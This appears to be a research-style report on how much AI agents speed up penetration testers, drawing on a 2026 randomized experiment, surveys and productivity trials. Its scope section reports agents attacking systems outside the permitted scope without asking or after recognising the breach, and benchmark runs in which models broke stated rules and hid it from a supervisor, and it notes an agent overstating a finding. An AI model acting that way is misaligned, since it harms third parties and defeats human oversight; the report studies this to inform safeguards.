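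She tried more approaches than the average intermediate on every challenge but spent less time on each approach, about 12 to 30 minutes. Schachner and Wachter suggest that this could help beginners learn strategy. But it didn't reliably save time. On CorpoFeed, she made 19 attempts, about five times as many as the average intermediate, and took about four times as long.

### What one person's times can support

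The student, who had a technical background but no hacking experience, solved four of these five challenges with an agent and models from 2024 and early 2025. Her results also show that a fault in the agent can waste hours of a novice's time. In her reflection, she wrote that the agent helped by giving her an overview and a place to start, which resembles the early gains among novices in RAND's trial.

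Her times can't show how much faster the agent made her, because nobody knows how long she would have taken without it. The beginners' average time divided by hers is 0.43 for CorpoFeed and 5.1 for Nokia, so the agent could look harmful or extremely useful depending only on which challenge is chosen. She took 13 hours in total on the four challenges she solved, and the intermediates' averages for those four add up to about 12.

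The averages are also unreliable. The beginners' 5.12 hours on Nokia comes from two people. Judging by the reported spread, one took about 15 minutes and the other about ten hours. One intermediate reported 18 hours on 60-seconds-to-flag, which accounts for much of that group's average. The respondents reported their own times. Most also had some experience of using AI for hacking, so they are not a no-AI comparison group.

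Some of the averages also include people who never solved the challenge. All four people who attempted KDF_Dream reported a time, but at most two of them solved it. Someone who gave up after an hour would lower the average, so the student looks slower there because she kept working. Schachner and Wachter sensibly ran no significance tests and described only where her results fell among the others'.

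An anecdote from Hack The Box suggests a much larger gain but is even weaker evidence. The winner of a small event for people using AI agents had no cybersecurity background and finished in 38 minutes, while the company gives an average solve time of 4.3 hours for its community. That would make the winner 6.8 times as fast, but the anecdote features the winner because of a fast time, whereas Schachner and Wachter chose their novice before knowing the results.

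One person could measure a real speed ratio by attempting many similar challenges and using AI on a randomly chosen half, but the ratio would apply only to that person.

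## A 2026 experiment with 40 testers on an open-ended penetration test

In November 2026, Yu and colleagues published the best evidence so far on how much AI adds to a tester's output. They randomly assigned testers to work with or without an AI agent on a task much closer to a client's test than to a CTF. In eight hours, testers with the agent reported 2.7 times as many valid findings as those without it. They also submitted three times as many claims for reviewers to check, and far more of these testers attacked systems outside the scope.

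### Eight hours on identical networks

Each of the 40 testers attacked a separate copy of the same simulated company network. The network had an outer zone that faced the internet, with a firewall protecting the web applications, and three internal zones for the office, operations and core systems. Testers received one starting address and a statement of the scope. To reach the internal zones, they first had to break into something in the outer zone.

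In each matched pair, one tester could not use any AI model, and the other could use only Claude Code, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash instead of one of Anthropic's own. Yu and colleagues chose this model partly because it does authorised security work without frequent refusals, so their results include little of the delay that refusals caused RAND's participants. They found no sign that the model had learned the scenario in training, since it got none of their six questions about hidden details of the network right.

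All but one participant in each group had at least what the researchers call "established" hands-on experience of penetration testing. Everyone received about $150 for completing the study.

### What counted as a finding

Counting findings rewards anyone who splits one weakness into five, so the researchers standardised the reports before comparing them:

1. They divided each report into candidate findings and removed repeated claims about the same system, weakness and result.
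2. They checked each candidate against the evidence of what the tester had done, and accepted it only if it showed a separate security result. Exporting more data from a database that the tester already controlled, for example, did not count again.
3. Two experts independently rated the severity of every distinct finding. A critical finding earned 8 points, a high one 5, a medium one 3, a low one 2 and a purely informational one 1.

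The experts agreed on 115 of the 128 distinct findings, and a third expert helped settle the rest. They rated a combined list rather than each person's report, so the same weakness earned the same points whoever found it.

### About 1.9 findings an hour instead of 0.7

| Result per tester | With AI | Without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings, mean | 15.3 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Findings, median | 14 | 2 | 7 |
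| High and critical findings, mean | 9.4 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Less severe findings, mean | 5.9 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Score, mean | 65.95 | 26.75 | 2.5 |
| Score, median | 56.5 | 13 | 4.3 |

Over eight hours, testers averaged about 1.9 findings an hour with AI and 0.7 without it, or one every 31 minutes instead of one every 86. AI increased minor findings by a larger percentage than serious ones, so the score rose by a slightly smaller percentage than the number of findings. High and critical findings still accounted for 78% of the gap in mean scores.

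In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI had both more findings and a higher score than the partner without it. If AI made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 2,500 experiments.

The size of the gain is less certain than its existence, because scores varied so much among the testers without AI. One of them scored 158, which was the highest score in the study and 30% of all the points in that group. The best score with AI was 135. Without that top tester, the mean for the group without AI would fall to about 20, and the ratio of mean scores would rise from 2.5 to 3.3. The ratio of median findings would also drop from 7 to 4.7 if the median tester without AI had made three findings instead of two.

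The tester with the top score didn't have the AI, so a very good tester can beat everyone who has it, at least on this network. The AI might still have helped that tester.

Yu and colleagues don't report results by level of experience. Their appendices give the number of testers at each level and each tester's score, but don't link the two. However, the tester with AI came out ahead in all but two pairs. If both members of every pair had the same level of experience, as the matching procedure aimed for, that includes at least eight of the ten pairs at the second-highest level, so the gain was not confined to the least experienced testers. It is impossible to tell whether they gained more than the others, and a breakdown by level would have been very unreliable anyway, because there were so few pairs at the top and bottom levels.

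### Getting inside the network

All 40 testers gained a foothold in the outer zone. Thirteen of the 20 with AI also made at least one finding on the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it, a completion uplift of 50 percentage points. A simple test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.003, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

This difference explains nearly all of AI's effect on how much of the network testers covered. Testers with AI made findings on an average of 5.7 systems, compared with 2.55 for those without it. But among testers who got inside, the averages were 7.8 with AI and 8.0 without, and among those who didn't, they were 1.9 with AI and 1.6 without. The three who got inside without AI were probably unusually skilled, so these figures don't show that AI stops being useful after the first break-in.

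Because getting inside matters so much, it is also risky to treat 2.7 as a speed ratio. Suppose a tester without AI makes two findings in the outer zone and would need nine hours to get inside. The test ends after eight hours, so the total stays at two. If AI makes every step 1.5 times as fast, the same tester gets inside after six hours and, at four findings an hour, makes eight more in the remaining two hours. The total is then ten, five times as many as without AI, although the tester worked only 1.5 times as fast.

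The ratio could also understate the speedup. If testers find the easy weaknesses first and each further one takes longer, someone working three times as fast will find fewer than three times as many. Both effects were probably present here. A firm can use the 2.7 ratio to estimate the extra output in a test of fixed length, but it can't conclude that a three-day job would now take little more than one day.

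### The same agent working alone

Working alone for the same eight hours, the agent made 22 valid findings and scored 76 points, more than the average tester who had the same agent. Working with a tester seems to have reduced the agent's findings per hour.

But the agent never got past the outer zone. It kept making findings in one web application there, and these were less serious on average (3.5 points each, compared with 4.3 for testers with AI). A client would have learned little from its 22 findings about whether a criminal could reach the core systems.

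This fits a weakness that other researchers have often seen in agents working alone. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes how researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 experimental studies and found that agents handle individual stages of an attack well but lose track of passwords, sessions and network routes between stages. In one benchmark the researchers cite, agents completed the whole sequence only 31% of the time. Better software around the model may fix much of this, since the research system Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 test networks, while the best of the systems compared with it did so in three.

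However, Yu and colleagues ran their agent only once, which is too little to show that the humans made the difference. Seven of the 20 testers with AI didn't get inside either. If the agent alone were as likely to succeed as a tester with AI, it would still fail a single run 35% of the time. Three failures in a row would have been much stronger evidence, because that would happen only about 4% of the time.

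The agent may also have found things that people missed. The two groups of testers together made 120 of the 128 distinct findings, so the other eight must have come from the agent alone.

### What the testers contributed

In the logs, all 20 testers with AI started by giving the agent the whole job, with a goal and a scope, and then intervened as it worked. Yu and colleagues identified 1,131 interventions and classified each by one or more purposes and by what the agent did next.

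| What the tester did | Interventions | Agent changed or added a direction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a target, method or next step | 544 | 45% |
| Set a limit or stopped the agent | 243 | 46% |
| Supplied information | 196 | 26% |
| Approved a proposal | 193 | 16% |
| Asked for information or a check | 146 | 18% |
| Pointed out an error | 40 | 20% |

Testers mostly directed the agent's attention and left the technical work to it. Slightly more than half of the interventions were replies to an agent that had stopped to wait for an answer. When testers stepped in unprompted, they were much more likely to restrict what the agent was doing. Only 40 interventions corrected a mistake. Reviewers later rejected a quarter of the candidate findings in these testers' reports, so the testers evidently missed many errors.

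Some of the testers' interventions probably determined whether they got inside. One tester's agent had stalled on the same web application that occupied the agent working alone. The tester sent it back to a different one, a finance application, through which it reached the internal network. Another agent concluded that it had run out of options, but found a way in after its tester asked it to explore more broadly. A third tester accepted a similar conclusion and stopped trying to go deeper. Judgement about when to give up on an approach seems to have mattered more here than knowledge of particular exploits, though a few examples can't establish that.

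People also saved time by noticing when something was taking too long. One stopped a slow attempt to guess passwords and moved the agent to other targets. Another knew from experience that an exploit should have finished sooner and asked the agent to investigate. The agent found the problem and eventually gained full control of an internal machine. One agent, in turn, pointed out that its tester had misread the network's routing information.

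Testers who intervened more scored higher (a correlation of 0.70). Of two testers who each used roughly 500 million tokens, one intervened 83 times and scored 135, and the other intervened 14 times and scored 12. A third tester scored 126 with only 27 interventions, but used three times as many tokens. The correlation doesn't prove that intervening causes higher scores, because an agent that is making progress also has more to ask about.

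The agent narrowed the range of attacks. Of the 13 testers with AI who got inside, 12 got in through the finance application. Two of the three who got inside without AI used a network gateway, which only one tester with AI tried, unsuccessfully. Testers without AI also made 16 findings that nobody with AI made, including one critical and ten high-severity findings. A client who hires a second tester to catch what the first one missed may therefore gain less if both use the same agent.

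Yu and colleagues don't report how much of the eight hours the testers with AI spent working rather than waiting. These testers intervened about 57 times each on average, or once every eight and a half minutes. If each intervention took four minutes of reading, thinking and typing, the average tester worked for less than four hours and made about four findings per working hour, nearly six times the rate without AI. If they watched the agent the whole time, the rate was still 1.9 findings per working hour.

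### The extra review work

Yu and colleagues put the agent's model fees at about 5% of what they paid participants, or roughly $7.50 per tester. Checking the testers' reports costs more because of the time it takes.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | 160 hours | 160 hours |
| Candidate findings | 411 | 139 |
| Accepted | 306 | 112 |
| Rejected | 105 (25.5%) | 27 (19.4%) |

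The burden comes mainly from volume. The rejection rates differ by only six percentage points, which could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that the reports written with AI were less accurate per claim. Not all the rejected candidates were false. Some lacked evidence, some restated part of another finding, and some described a real weakness but assigned it to the wrong machine. In one case, the agent reported a suspected flaw in a password-reset page as an account takeover, although it had never reset a password or logged in.

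Checking such claims can be slow. The evidence for one finding was often scattered across several of the 2,250 files that the researchers kept from the AI-assisted sessions, and a reviewer had to piece together what the agent had done. The researchers don't report how long this took, so the following calculation is only an illustration. If each candidate takes *r* hours to review, the number of accepted findings per hour of testing and review combined is

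306 / (160 + 411*r*) with AI, and

112 / (160 + 139*r*) without it.

The two are equal when *r* is about 8.9 hours, which is longer than the whole test. The gain shrinks at much shorter review times, but it disappears only if reviewing a single candidate takes that long.

| Review time per candidate | Accepted findings per hour, with AI | Without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.91 | 0.70 | 2.7 |
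| 15 minutes | 1.16 | 0.58 | 2.0 |
| 30 minutes | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.7 |
| 1 hour | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| 2 hours | 0.31 | 0.26 | 1.2 |

The break-even point is so high because both groups' findings need checking. For a firm that normally trusts its testers' reports and would review only those written with AI, it would be much lower, at 40 minutes of review per candidate.

Reviewers can also be the bottleneck. If a firm's senior staff can check at most 139 candidates a month, switching to AI-assisted reports would reduce its accepted findings from 112 to about 103. The firm would gain nothing from faster testing unless it also sped up review or reviewed the more serious candidates first.

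Testers can do some of this checking themselves. One tried to reproduce a result with the agent's demonstration code. The code failed, and the agent then corrected both the code and the report. Another asked the agent to review its draft, and the agent found inconsistencies and reran the test. Two more had the agent search its notes for results it had left out. According to Markovic, the San Bernardino researchers advise against letting the model that carries out an action also decide whether the action worked, so an agent's review of its own report should probably not be the only check.

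### Testing outside the scope

Fifteen of the 20 testers with AI tested something outside the scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. For a working tester, this may be the most serious drawback of using AI. Attacking a system without permission is a crime, and a system outside the scope may belong to another company or be too fragile to attack safely.

Testers took 505 out-of-scope actions with AI and 8 without it. Four testers accounted for 87% of the 505, and the other 11 who went out of scope with AI took between 1 and 11 each. The 505 total may understate the activity, because the researchers counted a scan of an entire forbidden subnet as a single action.

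Opportunity may explain part of the difference. More testers with AI reached the internal network, where they could discover other networks, and an agent performs many more actions than a person typing commands. But at least two of the 15 never made a finding on the internal network, and the agent working alone made 73 out-of-scope attempts without reaching it.

The scope was explicit from the start, but testing still went outside it in several ways. One tester asked the agent to test connections to two permitted subnets. The agent found another subnet and tested it without asking. In another session, the agent listed a forbidden network among its suggestions and the tester picked it. The agent treated the choice as permission and carried on even after recognising that the network was not in the original scope. In a third session, the agent refused to test networks outside the scope, but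 out-of-scope actions occurred later.

Agents also break rules when no human misleads them. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 web-hacking tasks that they could complete only by breaking the stated rules. The models broke them in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. These rates are deliberately a worst case, since a real job usually offers some permitted way to make progress. The AI judge that read the logs also tended to flag too much. DeepSeek's model was not among the eight.

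Claude Opus 4.8 broke the rules in 30% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 66%, although Opus was better at hacking when it had no restrictions. Writing the rules as a formal brief instead of a casual message had no consistent effect. In 46 runs, the model got the flag by a forbidden route but didn't submit it, so a supervisor who read only its final answer would not have known that it broke the rules.

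Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the scope in software, for example by checking every command against the list of permitted targets or routing all traffic through a gateway that blocks everything else. Once in place, these controls should take testers little time. They would not catch every breach, because some ScopeBench rules covered actions on permitted systems, such as changing who owns a support ticket, which a network filter can't easily distinguish from ordinary use.

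### One network, one model and one time limit

All 40 testers attacked the same network, and nearly everyone with AI who got inside did so through the same finance application. The result therefore depends heavily on how well DeepSeek's model could exploit that application. The advantage in access might have vanished on a network where the only way in was the gateway, which the one agent that tried it failed to breach. Testing on a second and third network would have helped a good deal with this problem, which more participants would not have fixed.

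The comparison group may also have been slower than testers who had never used AI. Almost all of the 167 people in the same paper's survey already used AI for penetration testing. If the participants were similar, half of them had to work without a tool they normally rely on.

DeepSeek's model was current but not the strongest available. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, the company reported a score of 88.1 on the cybersecurity test CyberGym, ahead of every rival it listed, but the model clearly trailed Claude Opus 5 on a hard academic exam and some programming tests. A stronger model might need much less steering. The OpenAI models that solved AISI's hardest network needed no steering, although a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin,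 2026) reports that the newer model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. But the median of its 12 runs was 15.4 hours, so at least half of them would have failed under an eight-hour limit.

The time limit also affects the comparison between testers with and without AI. In the week or two that a real test allows, more of the testers without AI would presumably have got inside. Those who got inside during the experiment covered as many systems as the testers with AI, so the gap in coverage could largely close over a longer test. AI would then save the days it takes to get in, which a one-day experiment can't measure.

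## What working testers report about reconnaissance, exploitation and reporting

Testing firms use AI most often for writing reports and for reconnaissance, and some say it has cut weeks of this work to days. Their accounts come from client work rather than experiments. Surveys of testers mostly cover how often they use AI, not how many hours it saves, and in a trial, software developers' estimates of their own time savings were badly wrong.

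### Who answered the surveys

Alongside their experiment, Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience. The median respondent had three years of hands-on experience, and 38% did not work in security roles. In the previous year, 95% had used AI for penetration testing, and 90% used it in more than a quarter of their projects. People volunteered through security communities and word of mouth, so keen AI users may have been more likely to respond. Nearly all the responses (96%) came from internet addresses in mainland China.

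CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security testing firms, surveyed companies instead of individuals. *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing* (Jones, 2026) summarises its first report, in which 69% of 62 firms across 19 countries used AI in penetration tests. CREST's second study, in November 2026, covered 26 firms that do threat-led testing, in which testers imitate a particular kind of attacker, often to test a bank. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 81% of these firms had moved beyond experimenting with AI, and that 65% expected it to support at least 40% of their threat-led testing tasks within a year.

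CREST's figures come from firms that sell penetration tests. These firms have commercial reasons both to look up to date and to argue that clients still need human testers.

### Reconnaissance

According to CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, a summary of the first report, 44% of organisations use AI for vulnerability scanning and enumeration (listing a target's services, accounts and other details). The share of all 62 firms may be lower, because CREST may have calculated its percentages only from firms that used AI. No whole number of firms out of 62 rounds to the 9% it gives for autonomous testing, but both figures would fit a base of 43, roughly the number of firms that used AI at all. If that was the base, about 31% of all the firms used AI for scanning and enumeration.

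In the November study, reconnaissance and preparation together were the second most common live use of AI. Preparing for a threat-led test includes reading intelligence about attackers and choosing which attack to imitate, and firms told CREST that AI sped up the intelligence analysis. Of the firms that used AI to imitate attackers, 86% said it made the imitation more accurate and realistic, which could make a test more useful to the client without making it shorter.

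Reconnaissance suits a language model because it involves a lot of reading, and many mistakes do little harm. If the model misidentifies a server's software, the tester usually finds out when trying to attack it. Overlooking a server is worse, because the server may then never get tested. But ordinary scanners had already automated much of this stage before language models. AI can save time setting up scans and interpreting the results, but the scans themselves take as long as before.

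Testers who use AI still have to intervene during reconnaissance. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the 20 testers with AI did so 232 times, or about 12 times each. The researchers didn't time each stage, so the experiment doesn't show how much time AI saved on reconnaissance.

### Exploitation

The surveys differ most on exploitation. In Yu and colleagues' survey, 90% of respondents used AI to write, adapt or run exploits in more than a quarter of cases. In CREST's first report, only 9% of firms used autonomous, agent-based testing. Simpson (2026), announcing that report for CREST, writes that firms relied heavily on human expertise for the riskier stages.

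The surveys asked different questions, which explains part of the gap. A tester who asks a chatbot to fix a script is using AI for exploitation but isn't doing autonomous testing. This can't explain the whole gap, because 91% of the AI users in the survey of individuals mainly used agents rather than chatbots. CREST published its figures in March 2026, eight months before the other survey, and agents improved a good deal in between. Firms may also be describing what their rules allow, while individuals describe what they do.

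Pogorelec reports that none of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question in the November study let AI test autonomously, but one commercial provider did.

Individuals, too, use AI much more than they trust it to work alone:

| Activity | Use AI in more than a quarter of cases | Think AI can do it alone or with limited checking |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing vulnerabilities and choosing where to attack | 92.9% | 44.2% |
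| Extending an attack chain after the first break-in | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Verifying a vulnerability and its impact | 79.5% | 36.8% |

This gap limits how much working time an agent can save, because a tester who has to make the key decisions can't leave the agent running unattended. Of the AI users in the survey, 87% said they still needed to intervene, most of them at key decision points. Even among the 60 people who normally handed the agent a whole goal, 46 needed to step in. Testers in the experiment intervened most often while extending an attack chain, which accounted for 31% of all interventions.

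Having a person approve every action can also slow the attack. Pogorelec notes that in a threat-led test, the delays may affect the assessment of how well the client detects and responds to an attack. Speed is therefore part of what the client is paying for in such a test.

The problems people meet depend on how much they hand over. Yu and colleagues let each respondent choose up to two common problems:

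| Problem | Human does the test, AI helps occasionally | Human delegates one task at a time | Human and AI plan together | Human sets the goal, AI does the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits that don't work | 39% | 37% | 39% | 18% |
| Losing track of logins, network routes and earlier steps | 39% | 59% | 46% | 25% |
| Going out of scope or taking unsafe actions | 6% | 26% | 17% | 43% |

People who delegated the whole goal complained less about broken exploits and more about scope. An agent that runs commands itself can often detect and repair a failed exploit before the human sees it, and it also has more opportunities to go out of scope. But people probably delegate more when their tools already work well, so the table doesn't show that delegating makes exploits more reliable.

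None of these survey figures measures how much faster exploitation becomes. The trials and contests provide better evidence on that, despite their small samples and artificial targets.

### Reporting

Reporting was the most common use of AI in both CREST studies. In the first, its share was 47%, slightly ahead of scanning and enumeration, according to the study's summary. Jones says firms mostly use AI when they have a lot of information to process, and that they use general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini for this.

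Jones adds that most of the efficiency gains come from tasks where a practitioner can review the output. Report writing is one such task, because testers who did the work themselves know what happened and can correct a draft much faster than they could write one. The time saved shrinks if an agent did most of the test, since the tester then has to find out what the agent did before checking the draft.

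Client confidentiality is a bigger obstacle in report writing than in most other tasks, because a report consists largely of sensitive client information. In the November study, 92% of firms said that sending client information to an external AI service requires the client's explicit approval. A third of the AI users surveyed by Yu and colleagues said that data and compliance rules limited their use of AI. A tester without approval can run a model locally, remove the sensitive details first, or write the report by hand, but the first two options also take some time.

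According to a remark from a discussion among CREST member firms in Abu Dhabi in February 2026, some organisations there used AI to shorten preparation and reporting, "in some cases from weeks to days". This is the closest CREST comes to giving a before-and-after time, and Jones does not name the firms or give hours.

The remark fits a wide range of speedups, such as 2 times (two working weeks cut to five days) or 7.5 times (three working weeks cut to two days). It also probably describes elapsed time rather than hours worked. Suppose a report takes 12 hours to write, then waits a week for a senior colleague to review it. If AI makes the draft tidy enough to skip the queue, the client gets it a week earlier, even if the tester saves only an hour or two. Firms with an impressive result are also more likely to mention it at a meeting about AI than firms whose reports take as long as before.

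None of the experiments described so far measured how long report writing took. Yu and colleagues had their testers write reports but judged the content, not the time taken. All 20 of their testers with AI used it to prepare their reports, and together they intervened 209 times while doing so. Their reports also left reviewers with far more claims to check. Reporting is the stage where firms use AI most, but estimates of how much time it saves therefore rest largely on testimony.

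Any hours saved may not make the test shorter or cheaper. Jones writes that many firms use the time for deeper investigation and broader coverage, and that the staff and review systems needed to use AI safely can raise costs in the short term. A client might see a better test at the same price and notice no change in speed.

### How much time checking takes

Three quarters of the AI users Yu and colleagues surveyed said they substantially checked the AI's vulnerability assessments, exploits and suggestions before acting on them. In CREST's November study, 92% of firms called validating AI output an essential skill for the coming year, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *資安滲透測試大舉導入AI 最新調查* (2026).

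AISI learned how misleading an easy start can be when it tested its own cloud systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a copy of its research platform that contained no real data. The imagined attacker already had the access of an ordinary researcher and wanted to reach other researchers' data. Staff tried three methods, each of which took more human time to set up than the one before:

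1. They asked a coding agent to review the platform's source code for security problems.
2. They ran an agent on the live copy and let it look for a way to data it shouldn't be able to read.
3. A security researcher worked with an agent interactively, approved each action and followed the best leads by hand.

Reviewing the source code was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but it also took the most human time. An experienced engineer who knew the code found that many of the problems were less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate compromises by the team, and others were harmless because of protections elsewhere in the code. Telling these apart from the real problems required AISI's most experienced engineers, whose time is presumably the hardest to spare.

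The other two methods gave clearer results. Both found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data by chaining five steps, which the staff thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find. One model found it for less than £150 in fees, and the whole project cost less than £1,000 in fees. AISI doesn't say how many hours its staff spent on each method, so the exercise ranks the methods by human time but can't show how large the differences were.

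A working attack is easier to check than a claim about source code, because the agent can demonstrate the attack. This may explain much of the difference between the methods.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* also concludes, from a larger exercise, that agents produce possible weaknesses much faster than people can validate them. Over a month, teams from nine British government organisations used AI to scan their published source code. They identified 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. Teams reduced the validation work by having other agents challenge each claim before a person saw it. One agent downgraded a weakness after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. These teams were reviewing code rather than attacking a client's network, but a tester with an agent faces a similar backlog of claims to check.

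### What the savings could mean for a 40-hour test

An invented example shows how savings in reporting and reconnaissance affect a whole job. Suppose a 40-hour test consists of 8 hours of reconnaissance, 22 of exploitation and 10 of reporting. AI halves the time for reconnaissance and reporting but doesn't speed up exploitation. The test then takes

4 + 22 + 5 = 31 hours,

a speed ratio of 40/31, or 1.29. If the tester also spends 3 hours checking the AI's output, the total is 34 hours and the ratio falls to 1.18.

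| Scenario | Reconnaissance | Exploitation | Reporting | Checking | Total | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 22 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 1.00 |
| AI halves reconnaissance and reporting | 4 | 22 | 5 | 0 | 31 | 1.29 |
| The same, with 3 hours of checking | 4 | 22 | 5 | 3 | 34 | 1.18 |
| The same, with 9 hours of checking | 4 | 22 | 5 | 9 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 3 hours of checking, and exploitation takes a quarter less time | 4 | 16.5 | 5 | 3 | 28.5 | 1.40 |

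The three hours of checking cancel a third of the nine hours saved. Exploitation matters most because it takes the most time. Cutting it by a quarter saves 5.5 hours, which is slightly more than halving the reporting time saves. Firms that use AI mainly for reporting and reconnaissance can therefore truthfully say it doubles their speed at those tasks, even though their tests as a whole become only modestly faster.

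The hours in this example are made up, and the split varies between jobs. Faster writing would help more on a small test with a long compliance report, and faster reconnaissance on a threat-led test with weeks of preparation.

### Developers who thought they were faster

The example assumes that testers know how much time AI saves them, but experienced software developers in a trial by METR did not. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who completed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

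| Effect of AI on the time per task | Change in time | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84 |

If a task would take two hours without AI, developers using AI would believe they had spent 1 hour 36 minutes on it when they had really spent 2 hours 23 minutes. Outside experts also wrongly expected a speedup, with economists predicting that AI would cut the time by 39% and machine learning experts predicting 38%. The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and even the low end is far from the developers' estimate.

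The measured result also relied on times that the developers reported themselves for each task. They did each task under only one condition, and their large error was in judging how long it would have taken under the other. A tester who says that AI halved the time for a report is making the same kind of judgement, because the tester has not also written that report without AI.

Work that takes less effort may also feel faster than it is, which could explain why the time people saved in Meta's trial was so weakly related to how helpful they found the AI.

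The slowdown itself probably doesn't apply to penetration testing. The developers knew their code extremely well, while a tester often starts with an unfamiliar network and has more to learn from an assistant. The developers also used tools that are now far out of date.

### METR's results with newer tools

METR (2026) tried to update the trial with a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (a speed ratio of 1.22), with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (a ratio of 1.04), with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include a slowdown.

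METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were often missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

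Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. Testers who run agents would have the same difficulty, so the hours they log could be inaccurate even if they report them honestly.

METR believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much. The earlier trial, in which developers were slower with AI, therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that current AI slows professionals down. It remains useful for showing how much people's impressions of their speed can differ from measured times.

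### Faster work and more valuable work

METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question.

AI makes some tasks so quick that people start doing them even though they matter little. METR's example is an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data, which would take a long time to build by hand but may add little to the project. In a penetration test, the equivalent might be a long appendix describing every harmless configuration detail. If AI writes in ten minutes what would have taken six hours by hand, a tester could claim to have saved nearly six hours, but the test has become ten minutes longer if nobody would have written the appendix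 without AI.

Some of the answers still seem to have been too high. METR's own employees, many of whom presumably knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. But the survey covered newer tools than the earlier trial, so much of the reported gain may be real.

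METR studied developers, and nobody knows whether penetration testers misjudge their savings by as much. The developers overestimated theirs by about 40 percentage points. If testers do the same, a believed saving of 50% on reconnaissance and reporting would really be 10%. In the 40-hour example, those two stages would take 7.2 and 9 hours, and the whole test would take 38.2 hours, a speed ratio of only 1.05. This figure needs no further deduction for checking, because the time measured in METR's trial already included it.

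## Why studies disagree on whether novices or experts gain more speed

Four studies compare how much AI speeds up people of different skill levels. RAND's trial and the reverse engineering study point to larger gains for novices, Hack The Box's contest points to larger gains for top competitors, and Meta's trial found little gain for either group.

| Study | Who counted as skilled | Tool | What was timed | Gain for the less skilled | Gain for the more skilled |
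|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's trial | People who reported experience such as professional testing | Chatbot | Phases that the same person completed with and without AI | 9 min 12 s per phase | 1 min 44 s per phase |
| Reverse engineering study | People who described themselves as experts | AI buttons and a chat window in a decompiler | Points of understanding per minute | Rate roughly doubled | Marginal |
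| RAND's trial | Technical participants, some with a cybersecurity background | Chatbots | Time to complete a challenge, finishers only | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Hack The Box's contest | Teams that finished in the top 5% | AI agents | Median solve time, solvers only | 1.4 times as fast (whole field) | 4.1 times as fast |

The novices' gain in reverse engineering is the only one in the table that researchers found to be statistically significant. Even that doesn't show novices gained more than experts. *Decompiling the Synergy* tested each group separately, and one group's gain can easily be significant and the other's not, even when the true gains are similar. Some of the disagreement between the studies may therefore be due to chance.

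The groups are also hard to compare across studies. The novices in the reverse engineering study had two years of experience on average, so some of them might have counted as technical participants at RAND. Different measures of skill can also classify the same people differently. At the university contest that Tang and colleagues studied, eight of the ten best scorers in the study had entered at most two earlier CTFs, so they would have counted as beginners by number of contests. Yet nearly all of them rated their own knowledge of the subject as intermediate or better. One student on a three-person team had entered only one earlier CTF but earned 60% of the team's points.

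### Novices have more missing knowledge

AI can save testers time by supplying facts or methods they lack. Novices lack more of these, so they should gain more speed, especially at steps that depend on textbook knowledge. Experts should gain at those steps too, if the model supplies an answer faster than they can work it out.

In the reverse engineering study, one novice wrote that the model recognised two standard algorithms "almost instantly", and experts also got through functions implementing such algorithms two to three times as fast with AI. In RAND's trial, novices gained the most on the opening questions, where basic knowledge probably mattered most.

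Meta's result fits less well, because its novices lacked a lot of knowledge and still gained little. But they already had a search engine, which can supply many textbook facts, and Llama 3 405B helped least with the hard steps.

A novice can know more facts and still not know which parts of a problem matter. With AI, novices made 53% fewer return visits to the function that loaded the flag. But they kept returning to a long file-listing function they didn't need to understand. Basque and colleagues suggest that experts' skill kept them from wasting time there.

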